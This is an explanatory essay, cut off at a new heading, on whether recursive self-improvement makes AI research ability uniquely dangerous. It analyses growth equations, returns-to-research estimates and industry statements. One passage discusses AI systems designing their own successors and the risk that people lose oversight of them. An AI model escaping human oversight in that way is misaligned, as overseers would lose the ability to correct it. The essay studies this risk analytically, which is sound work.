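# Do the returns to automated AI research justify singling out AI research ability as a danger?

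## The argument for singling out AI research ability

AI research ability is an AI system's ability to do the work that produces better AI systems, such as writing code and choosing and running experiments. Some proposals to restrict AI treat this ability as more dangerous than any other, including the ability to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The usual reason is that a system good at AI research can speed up its own improvement, or that of its successors, so a gain in this ability brings further gains. This argument depends partly on the returns to AI research. In many fields each advance makes the next one harder to find, and if the same is true of AI research, each gain may be smaller than the last.

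### What AI research consists of

In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, divides the building of a large model into engineering and research. Engineering means writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing training. Research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. Anthropic says Claude can already match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but large gaps remain in its ability to choose goals. The company also thinks that most progress is made incrementally, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and that ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind all current frontier models, arrive years apart. If that is right, a system with mediocre judgement could still do most of the work of AI research.

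Progress in AI comes from better software and from more or better computing hardware. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) count data, algorithms, code and research processes as software. Computing power, or compute, has three uses that later arguments distinguish. Training compute produces a released model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs models that are already trained. Researchers can use a software improvement in further research almost at once, whereas new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. Chan and colleagues, like most people who make the modern argument, therefore concentrate on software.

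The standard measure of software progress is algorithmic efficiency, written A, which doubles when the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Between 2019 and 2026, the training compute needed to match GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700, which is between nine and ten doublings of A, or about one every nine months.

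In the simplest models, capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, so doubling either has the same effect. According to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect, algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training has grown about threefold a year and training compute four- to fivefold. Measured in doublings, software would then account for roughly two fifths of the growth in their product. The two contributions can't be cleanly separated, though, because some algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs and would have helped much less without the growth in chips.

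### Good's argument and its gap

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. In a longer passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *Technological Singularity*, Good added that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, and that it would more probably than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

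Good's argument doesn't justify the word "unquestionably". If a machine can design a better machine, only one step of improvement follows, but Good needed a series of steps. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), finds an implicit assumption in the passage that the first system builds a second, the second a third, and so on. Chalmers restates the argument this way in *The Singularity*, with each generation of machines creating more intelligent ones.

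Each machine could design a better one, as Good required, without the total improvement ever becoming large. If the first machine improves on its predecessor by 10 per cent, the next by 5, the next by 2.5, and the gain keeps halving, the total improvement never reaches 22 per cent. The steps could also stay the same size but take longer and longer. The fact that machines can design better machines therefore does not show that each step will be as large or as quick as the last. Cunningham and colleagues quote Good's sentence and make the same objection, that an explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or some other input runs short.

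Good's definition also assumed what a modern version has to argue for. His machine was better than people at everything, so it needed no human help with any part of machine design, and it posed any danger that comes with superior intellect from the start. A system that is merely very good at AI research may still need people for parts of the design, and it may not pose those dangers.

### Loop, acceleration and explosion

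Much of the disagreement comes from using one name for three ideas. A feedback loop exists when an improvement in a system raises the rate of its later improvement. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up even when outside inputs, such as human labour and chips, stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues define an intelligence explosion strictly, as capability going to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues use the term more loosely, for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. An intelligence explosion driven by better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

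The table shows how many months each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes in four scenarios. In each one, an imaginary company's staff and chips never change, and its first doubling takes 24 months.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 24 | 36 | 48 | 60 | 168 |
| Feedback loop, no acceleration | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 | 132 |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | 24 | 12 | 8 | 6 | 50 |
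| Explosion in the strict sense | 24 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 45 |

With a feedback loop but no acceleration, better AI tools bring every later doubling forward, and the company completes four doublings three years sooner, but progress still slows down. In the row for self-sustaining acceleration, the wait for each doubling is 24 months divided by the number of that doubling. Progress then speeds up forever and the hundredth doubling arrives after a little over ten years, but total progress is still finite at every date.

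In the explosive case, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 48 months. The numbers come from a model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985 and Ord retells. Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who run on the chips they improve. Each doubling of chip speed doubles the researchers' speed, which halves the time to the next doubling.

The two accelerating worlds would produce identical figures for three years and differ by five months after four doublings. Observers inside them could hardly tell from early data which world they were in, and for most practical purposes the difference would not matter. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects literal infinity. He also proves that, when improvement comes in discrete rounds, infinite growth by a finite date requires infinitely many rounds, so the time per round must shrink towards zero. Large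 training runs can last three months or more, and although developers may shorten them, some minimum length seems certain. On his analysis, an explosion would by default outpace any exponential without ever becoming infinite. The interesting dispute is therefore about how far self-sustaining acceleration goes and how long it lasts.

People also use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" in different senses, which adds to the confusion. In a note on the research by Cunningham and colleagues, two of its authors at METR, an organisation that evaluates the capabilities of AI systems, found that some people use the phrase for any feedback, others for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others for improvement without human involvement. So people who agree on every fact about a company's laboratories can still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has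 begun there.

### The modern case in six premises

The argument below is fuller than Good's. It combines parts found in the recent literature, but none of the works named here states it in this form.

1. AI research ability contributes to its own improvement.
2. The returns to AI research are high enough for the process to sustain itself, even though advances become harder to find.
3. No other input stops the process: neither compute, nor data, nor time, nor work that only people can do.
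4. The gains reach dangerous abilities, and do not stay confined to the improvement of algorithms.
5. No other ability feeds back into AI progress as strongly.
6. The danger comes from this acceleration, and not only from the level of ability that AI systems reach.

From these it would follow that AI research ability is uniquely dangerous, and that a restriction on AI should begin there.

Premise 1 is the least controversial. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, and new models are made partly of code. But the premise establishes little, because other technologies also feed back on themselves. Chan and colleagues note that better chips power better chip-design tools, yet nobody proposes to ban chip-design software for that reason. Cunningham and colleagues think that arguably most technologies feed back on themselves in some way.

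Chan and colleagues list four frictions that could hold the process back. One of them, diminishing returns, threatens premise 2. Economists measure the returns to research with a number, r, which is how many times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. In the simplest models, once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if r is above one and fades if r is below one. The other three frictions threaten premise 3. Experiments need compute and training needs data; some tasks may be hard to automate; and some processes, such as long training runs, take time however clever the researchers are. A high r doesn't help if one of these inputs becomes a bottleneck, meaning that its scarcity limits progress however plentiful the others are.

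Premise 4 is easy to overlook because Good's definition made it unnecessary. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which are useful for improving algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy and the wider world. Only the narrow capabilities have to improve for the loop to continue. A company's algorithms could therefore improve very quickly while its models improved slowly in biology or persuasion. Anthropic expects that an automated AI researcher's skills would transfer to the rest of science, but it gives no measurement of this transfer.

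On premise 6, Chan and colleagues describe three dangers: capabilities advance faster than society can adapt, people lose oversight of the systems, and whoever is ahead escapes the usual checks on power. The first danger depends on speed, but oversight could be lost even at the present pace of progress, because people who hand AI research over to machines may lose the opportunity and the expertise to catch faults.

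The debate over diminishing returns bears mainly on premise 2, while the word "uniquely" rests on premise 5, and one can be settled without the other. If r is well above one, research ability drives an acceleration, but some other ability might drive one too, in which case the argument for restricting research ability alone would fail. If r is below one, the loop cannot sustain itself, but it may still multiply each gain by more than any rival loop does, and research ability would still be special, though to a lesser degree. Showing that diminishing returns make gains in research ability no more explosive than gains in other abilities requires comparing them, which an estimate of r does not do.

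Chan and colleagues give a reason to think the software loop is unusual. As AI systems take over more research tasks, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the process that produces the next one. But they compare the loop with earlier technologies such as chips, while premise 5 concerns AI's other abilities. The most obvious rival to research ability is any ability that customers will pay for, because AI firms can spend the revenue on chips, which raise capability. Cunningham and colleagues include this economic loop in their model and think it is plainly operating inside AI firms already, although they expect the larger economic loops to run more slowly than the research loop.

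### Who holds the argument, and who doubts it

People inside the AI companies are largely responsible for singling out AI research ability. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, is about the prospect of a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic calls this "not inevitable" and would like the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. But on current evidence it thinks a milder future is most likely, in which AI does most of the work and people still set the direction and judge the results.

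On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan 2026) reports that senior executives were among the signatories, and Willison (2026) names Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. The letter, reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, says that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace "automated AI development". *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, published by The Decoder, notes that they do not ask for a stop or a pause. The signatories also say that it is hard to predict how much automation will accelerate progress,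 so they treat premise 2 as a serious risk but leave open whether it is true.

The doubts vary in strength. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) from the research institute RAND, finds that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, and that it is unclear how much AI is accelerating AI research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate, very roughly, that the feedback is still too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, though it appears to be strengthening, and the two at METR say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Ord, who has done the most to challenge the mathematics of infinite growth, still thinks that recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. He thinks it might warrant restrictions such as monthly speed limits on gains in capability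 and bans on certain approaches.

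## What growth models say about automated research

Premise 2 of the argument is that automated research could sustain itself even though advances become harder to find. Better AI systems add to research effort, but each advance uses up some of the easier improvements. Economists had an equation for this growing difficulty long before anyone could automate research, and a single substitution adds AI's contribution to research effort.

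### The Jones equation

In many growth models of the early 1990s, a fixed number of researchers could keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever, and more researchers would make it grow permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this prediction. The number of researchers had risen enormously and growth rates had not. He changed the model so that it fitted the record. With A for algorithmic efficiency and R for research effort, his equation for AI is:

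rate of change of A = R^λ × A^(1−β)

A full version has a constant in front, which sets the units and can be ignored here.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers working in parallel would make twice as much progress. In practice, some researchers test the same idea, or test ideas that a smaller team would have skipped, so λ is probably lower. At λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate of progress by about 52 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises the rate about fourfold.

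The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, or proportional improvement per year:

growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

If β is zero, the same effort always brings the same percentage improvement, as in the older models. If β is 0.5, the same effort brings half the percentage improvement once A has quadrupled. The absolute improvement is still twice as large, because half the percentage applies to four times the base. Absolute improvements shrink as A grows only when β is above 1.

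If research effort never changes, R^λ is constant while A^β keeps rising, so the growth rate falls towards zero for any positive β. Progress never stops, but each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before, which is 41 per cent longer at β = 0.5 and 68 per cent longer at β = 0.75.

To keep the growth rate steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of A therefore requires research effort to double β/λ times. The inverse, λ/β, is r, the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when effort doubles once. If r is 0.5, effort has to double twice for efficiency to double once. (The definition of r refers to cumulative effort, but when effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time, the cumulative total doubles as often as the yearly amount.) In the long run, A grows at r times the growth rate of research effort. Jones therefore concluded that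 long-run growth depends on factors such as population growth, which research policy doesn't control. Economists call such models semi-endogenous, because research inside the model produces the growth while something outside it sets the long-run rate.

### Letting AI do the research

The substitution appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Suppose that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of chips. If the systems become twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R in the growth equation gives:

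growth rate of A = A^λ ÷ A^β = A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, which is the same as r > 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress speeds up with no help from outside. If λ is smaller, progress slows down. If the two are equal, A grows at a constant exponential rate. Epoch AI adds that whenever r is above 1 in this model, A goes to infinity in finite time.

Cunningham and colleagues state the condition for accelerating growth in a form that also covers partial automation. They add up the elasticities of every route by which a higher A affects the next improvement in A. The direct route has an elasticity of 1−β. The route through more capable AI systems has an elasticity of λ when AI does all the research, and a lower one when it does only part. Growth accelerates if the sum is above 1, so the elasticity of the route through AI must exceed β.

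When λ is 0.6, β determines whether successive doublings get faster or slower. If β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into about 15 times the length of the first. If β is 0.75, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last. The table compares both cases with research by a fixed human staff, assuming that the first doubling takes one year in every row.

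| | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, fixed human staff | 1.41 years | 22.6 years | 75 years |
| β = 0.5, AI does the research (r = 1.2) | 0.93 years | 0.54 years | 7.5 years |
| β = 0.75, fixed human staff | 1.68 years | 108 years | 264 years |
| β = 0.75, AI does the research (r = 0.8) | 1.11 years | 2.5 years | 16.7 years |

Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the one that ends in an explosion, where a fixed human staff would need 75 years for ten doublings. This finding therefore can't rule out an explosion by itself. The outcome depends on whether ideas get harder to find faster than the growing AI workforce can make up for.

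In the table, the threshold at r = 1 also looks less important than its prominence in the debate suggests. Raising r from 0.8 to 1.2 cuts the time needed for ten doublings of efficiency, an increase of about a thousandfold, by a little more than half. Handing the research to AI cuts that time by 90 per cent or more at either value of r.

The value of r also doesn't determine how fast growth accelerates, which depends on the difference between λ and β. If both are halved, from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.3 and 0.25, r is still 1.2, but the model takes about 29 times as long as the first doubling to diverge, instead of 15 times. Solomonoff's model of researchers who speed up their own chips is the extreme case where λ is 1 and β is 0, with no duplicated work and no depletion of ideas. Estimating how fast growth accelerates, as well as whether it does, requires separate values for λ and β, which are hard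 to get. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods for fitting the Jones equation, warns that poor data and strong correlations between inputs and outputs can make the estimates highly uncertain or unreliable.

Full automation could make progress jump in pace even if r is below 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after full automation, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. If research effort rose a thousandfold, to take an illustrative figure, and λ were 0.6, the pace of progress would immediately rise about 63-fold. With r at 0.8, the pace would then slowly fall, returning to its old level after some 40 doublings. Scarce compute for experiments might prevent any such jump.

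### How quickly ideas get harder to find

The best-known measurements of β come from economists studying other industries. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of a technology with the research that went into it. The paper defined research productivity as the growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers, which it estimated by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. If the older growth models were right, research productivity would stay constant.

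Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell in almost every area they studied. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for half a century (Moore's law), but each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. An earlier version of their paper (2017) put the decline in research productivity for chips at 6.8 per cent a year. They found a decline of about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and a similar decline for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. In the American economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Most of that fall mirrors the rise in effort, and slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two.

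Some growth theorists suggested that research productivity could appear to fall in figures for a whole economy even if it stays constant within each line of research, because the extra researchers spread out over more and more products. Bloom and colleagues therefore studied narrow fields one at a time. They also checked individual firms, using less reliable data, and found falling research productivity in more than 85 per cent of them.

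Such a result can depend heavily on the years chosen, as it does for new drugs. In the *Online Appendix* (2019) to the paper, research effort on drugs rises ninefold from 1970, while the number of drugs approved each year shows little trend. Research productivity is down by a factor of 11 in 2007 but, after a recovery, by a factor of only 5 in 2014.

The appendix also gives β by field. Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology grows. They assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles research effort, so λ is 1 and r is 1/β. The figures below come from a robustness check in which they assume that researchers' wages rose one percentage point a year faster than in their main analysis. The last column is 1/β, calculated from their rounded figures.

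| | Yearly change in research productivity | β | r, if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density (Moore's law) | −5.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Productivity of the semiconductor industry | −4.6% | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| Firms, by sales | −10.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| US agriculture | −2.7% | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Whole US economy | −4.1% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Soybeans | −3.4% to −6.3% | 2.9 to 5.5 | 0.2 to 0.3 |
| Corn | −5.2% to −8.9% | 3.8 to 6.4 | 0.2 to 0.3 |

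The ranges for the crops reflect different ways of counting research spending, and the choice can matter a great deal. Under one of the two counts for cotton, research productivity rises by 2.3 per cent a year and β is negative.

Chips have the lowest β in the table, although they are the usual example of ideas getting harder to find. Research productivity falls faster per year for chips than for the economy as a whole, but chip density also grew by about 35 per cent a year. Per doubling of the technology, research therefore became harder much more slowly for chips than for the economy, and the equation for automated research depends on the difficulty per doubling. The 18-fold increase in researchers, which can be cited as evidence against an explosion, comes from the field where the returns were highest.

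β varies widely across fields, which is a reason not to borrow a value for AI from any of them. For the US economy, Epoch AI takes an r of about 0.32 (a β of about 3.1) from the published paper and gets a median r of 0.25 when it repeats the estimate. It finds much higher values of r for several kinds of software. Even for the economy, a low r doesn't rule out explosive growth, because the threshold of 1 applies to a loop with a fixed stock of machines. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) models an economy that can also reinvest its output in machines and AI workers, and growth can then accelerate even at an r of 0.32.

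Some critics object to using proportional growth as the measure. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a note from an American think tank on an early version of the paper, calls it odd to treat exponential growth as normal. After 25 doublings, a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds more transistors than all the earlier ones together. On this view, it's hardly surprising that the next doubling takes more people. According to an essay published by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the two sides largely agree that a constant proportional gain has tended to need growing research effort. They disagree about whether proportional gains are the right measure. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

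The proportional measure is the right one for automated research, because doubling efficiency from any starting level doubles the research that a given set of chips can do. The feedback loop therefore depends on how many doublings of effort it takes to double efficiency again. An absolute gain that is enormous relative to the technology of 1970 adds little to the loop if it is small relative to today's technology.

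### When people still do part of the work

Everything so far assumes that AI does all the research. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) ask what happens when people still do some of the tasks. They start from Baumol's cost disease, a pattern the economist William Baumol described in the 1960s. When productivity rises quickly in some industries, such as farming, those industries shrink as a share of the economy, and services whose productivity rises slowly take up a growing share. Growth may then depend less on what an economy does well than on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

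The same thing can happen inside a laboratory. Suppose every research project needs fixed amounts of ten tasks, each task takes a tenth of the researchers' time, and AI takes over nine of them at no cost. The researchers can now spend all their time on the tenth task, so they finish ten times as many projects as before, but no more than that, however good AI becomes at the other nine.

Fixed amounts are an extreme assumption. A laboratory can partly make up for poor choices of experiment by running more experiments. Aghion and colleagues allow for this with an elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If it is one half, automating nine tenths of the tasks gives a ceiling of a hundred times the original output instead of ten. Whenever the elasticity is below 1, there is a ceiling. As research effort approaches it, R becomes almost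 constant. The Jones equation then behaves as it does with a fixed human staff, and growth fades for any positive β, even if r is 1.2 or 5.

The ceiling rises if AI keeps taking over more tasks. In an example about the production of goods, Aghion and colleagues assume that machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The economy approaches full automation but grows at a steady exponential rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income because the few tasks they keep are essential and expensive. If research followed the same path, research effort would grow exponentially and A would grow at r times that rate, so progress would be rapid but would not accelerate.

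That result depends on the pace of automation, which Aghion and colleagues treat as given from outside. They say that economists don't know enough to specify it properly. In AI research, the pace depends on the research itself, because better AI systems take over the remaining tasks. If each improvement in A lets AI take over a larger fraction of what people still do, the ceiling could rise faster than exponentially. If AI takes over the last human task, the ceiling disappears and the condition λ > β applies in full. Work that accounts for little of a laboratory's budget, such as deciding which experiments to run, could therefore determine whether there is any acceleration.

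### Does twice the efficiency mean twice the research?

The derivation also relied on the assumption that doubling A doubles R. This is convenient, but there are reasons to think that R could increase by more or less than that.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that research effort, R, rises in proportion to efficiency, A. If R instead rises in proportion to A^m, so that the original assumption is m = 1, the growth rate becomes A^(mλ−β), and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/m. With r = 1.2, progress slows down if each doubling of efficiency multiplies research effort by less than about 1.78. With r = 0.8, progress speeds up if each doubling multiplies it by more than about 2.4. Both figures seem plausible.

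One reason for a lower m is that A measures the compute needed to train a model, while the amount of research that AI can do also depends on the compute needed to run one. A method that halves the compute needed for training doesn't automatically let a company run twice as many copies. Epoch AI notes that some of its own figures describe efficiency in training or in the use of data, and that the threshold of 1 doesn't strictly apply to those. It adds that experiments may not need much less compute as software improves. In that case the simple model overstates the argument for a software explosion, because AI researchers who think twice as much still have to wait for the same experiments.

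A higher m is possible because better software can make models more capable as well as cheaper. A company can use what it saves on training to train a more capable model. Forethought thinks that, in recent years, new capabilities have done much more than lower costs to make AI systems useful. The same may hold for research. Two copies of a mediocre researcher will often duplicate each other's work, which λ accounts for, but a single researcher with better judgement avoids this problem. Nobody has a settled way to convert better judgement into a number of extra researchers, so m is currently largely a matter of opinion.

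### Why the model cannot hold all the way to infinity

With r = 1.2 and a first doubling of one year, A reaches infinity in the growth model after about 15 years. No real process could do this. An AI model that takes 10^25 arithmetic operations to train would need only one operation after 83 halvings, and the true minimum must be far higher. In the example, the 83rd doubling ends about two and a half weeks before A reaches infinity.

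Ord takes the minimum length of a training run to rule out literal infinity, but that minimum would matter much earlier. By the twenty-first doubling, a little over 11 years into the example, each doubling has to take three months or less. If every doubling needs a new training run and those runs still take three months, the acceleration has to stop around there, but by then efficiency has already risen about a millionfold.

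The exponents may also change long before any such limit. The Jones equation treats λ and β as constants, and researchers estimate them from decades when people did the research and chips kept improving. Cunningham and colleagues allow all the elasticities in their model to vary, and they expect that bottlenecks may well lower them over time. An acceleration could then sustain itself for a while before fading, which they call a growth spurt. In that case, an r above 1 today would apply only to the next few doublings and wouldn't settle how many more will follow.

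## Estimates of the returns to AI software research

Published estimates of r for AI software fall on both sides of 1, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration in the simple growth model. Most of them come from dividing the rate at which algorithms have improved by the rate at which research effort has grown, so the disagreement is mainly about those two rates.

### The ratio and when it holds

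Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. When progress has been steady for several years, growing effort is exactly making up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and then:

r = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of R

Both growth rates have to be in doublings per year or in logarithms, because yearly percentages give the wrong ratio. If efficiency and effort both triple each year, each doubles about 1.6 times a year and r is 1. If efficiency grows tenfold a year while effort still triples, efficiency doubles about 3.3 times a year and r is about 2.1.

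The ratio misleads when progress isn't steady. Suppose efficiency and effort both triple this year, and λ is 0.6. If the growth rate of efficiency is rising by 10 per cent a year, effort is more than making up for the growing difficulty, and the true r is about 1.17. If the growth rate is falling by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.86. Most studies have only an average rate of progress over several years, so they have to assume that progress was steady.

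Progress apparently sped up at one leading company. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee, quotes a study in which METR estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A ratio calculated over the whole period would therefore tend to understate r. But AI systems may have done some of the additional research, which a count of human staff would miss. In that case, effort grew faster than the count suggests, and the ratio would overstate r.

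### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ by an order of magnitude, largely because they count different things. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects the first four estimates in the table, and Forethought reports the last. The final column divides each figure by the same growth in effort, 2.36-fold a year, which is Tadepalli's estimate of staff growth at the leading AI companies since late 2022.

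| What the estimate counts | Period | Gain per year | r, if effort grows 2.36-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains in training efficiency that don't depend on the scale of training | 2012–2023 | 1.09-fold | 0.1 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed accuracy | from 2012 | 2.5-fold | 1.1 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.2 |
| Compute to run a language model at a fixed score on science questions | 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.4 |
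| Cost of running a language model of fixed performance, whatever the cause | from late 2021 | 10-fold | 2.7 |

The best-known estimate, for training language models, is based on 231 models and has a 95 per cent interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold a year. It covers only pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, so it leaves out later improvements such as fine-tuning, better prompts and software tools built around the model. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often raised performance in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and occasionally as much as a hundredfold increase.

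The lowest figure comes from a study that retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations. The study accounted for a 6,930-fold total gain over eleven years, or about 2.2-fold a year, but only a 2.6-fold gain over the whole period was independent of the scale of training. Whether the rest would continue on a fixed stock of chips is a separate question.

The compute needed to run a model matters most for the feedback loop, but it is the measure with the least data. The 3.2-fold figure is based on the prices of a small set of open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) over about a year and a half, and its 90 per cent interval runs from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold.

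Unadjusted price declines overstate progress in AI software. Tadepalli cites falls of between 9-fold and 900-fold a year in the price of a fixed level of performance, depending on the benchmark and the level. Some of that reflects cheaper hardware and changes in pricing. Companies also use additional training compute to produce smaller models that are cheaper to run, which shifts compute from running models to training them without letting a fixed stock of chips support much more research.

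Older estimates for individual applications vary even more. OpenAI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every 16 months from 2012 to 2019. The doubling time was 4 months for systems that play the board game Go and 25 days for the video game Dota, although both figures came from rougher analyses of shorter periods. Forethought gives the most weight to language models. It considers a doubling time of about 8 months, based on training, probably too long and one of about 4 months, based on running costs, probably too short. It settles on 6 months, which means efficiency grows fourfold a year. With effort growing 2.36-fold a year, that would make r about 1.6.

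### How fast research effort grows

The growth of effort is just as hard to estimate. OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and headcount across the AI laboratories grew about 2.4-fold. Effort grew about 3.2-fold a year if the measure also includes the compute used for experiments. But research and engineering staff across the sector grew by only about 23 per cent a year. Tadepalli's central figure for algorithmic progress is 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07 for laboratory staff, 0.8 for staff and experimental compute combined, and 4.4 for staff across the sector.

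Choosing between these measures means deciding whose work produces the progress. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who published new estimates of r in 2025, think every available measure gets this wrong. Some studies count papers in one branch of AI, but researchers also use ideas from other branches. The Transformer, for example, uses residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network and owe much to work in computer vision. A count of papers about language would miss that work. A count of one company's staff misses the academic research that all the companies use.

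Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, including academic research would lower the estimated growth of research effort and raise the estimate of r. But academic ideas may be of little use to companies if nobody can tell whether they work at the scale of the largest models.

### Estimates by field

*Estimating Idea Production*, by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, gives the earliest set of estimates in the table below. Their best data came from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. Its developers test every proposed change and estimate how much each new version improves the engine's playing strength. According to Epoch AI, the researchers converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have produced the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests. Because both series were detailed,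 they could fit the growth equation to changes over time and not just to two averages.

For the other fields, they had only one average rate of progress, along with the number of people publishing relevant papers. They started from a wide range of plausible values for the exponents and narrowed it using that single piece of data, a method Epoch AI calls far from perfect. Ho and Whitfill later applied the same approach to computer vision and language models, measuring effort by the number of papers.

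| Software | Measure of effort | Central r | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (2024) | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming (2024) | Authors of papers | 1.1 | Includes 1 |
| Computer vision (2024) | Authors of papers | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (2024) | Authors of papers | 1.6 | Includes 1 |
| Solvers for logic problems (2024) | Authors of papers | 3.5 | Includes 1 |
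| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The interval for chess covers 95 per cent and the other numerical intervals cover 90 per cent. Only the interval for language models lies entirely above 1, and its lower end is just above 1.

Epoch AI gives the most weight to the chess estimate because the data are best there, and describes the result as weak evidence against an explosion. But chess engines are very different from language models, and the chess estimate measures effort by the number of experiments rather than the number of researchers. It may therefore reflect the returns to testing more than the returns to having more or better researchers. Some of the other estimates concern software closer to modern AI, but the one for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error)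 concerns the use of data rather than compute.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a second approach for language models. They took a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and divided it by the growth of OpenAI's staff and spending on compute, giving compute about two thirds of the weight. Combined effort grew about 3.2-fold a year, so r comes to about 0.96, half the value they got from counting papers. Changing only the measure of effort moved the central estimate from well above the threshold to just below it.

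Ho and Whitfill point out another problem with the estimates from papers. Some of the fits put λ above 1, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. That is hard to believe, because researchers often duplicate each other's work. Ho and Whitfill hope that errors in λ and β partly cancel in the ratio of the two, but they can't show this.

### Adjusting the figures by judgement

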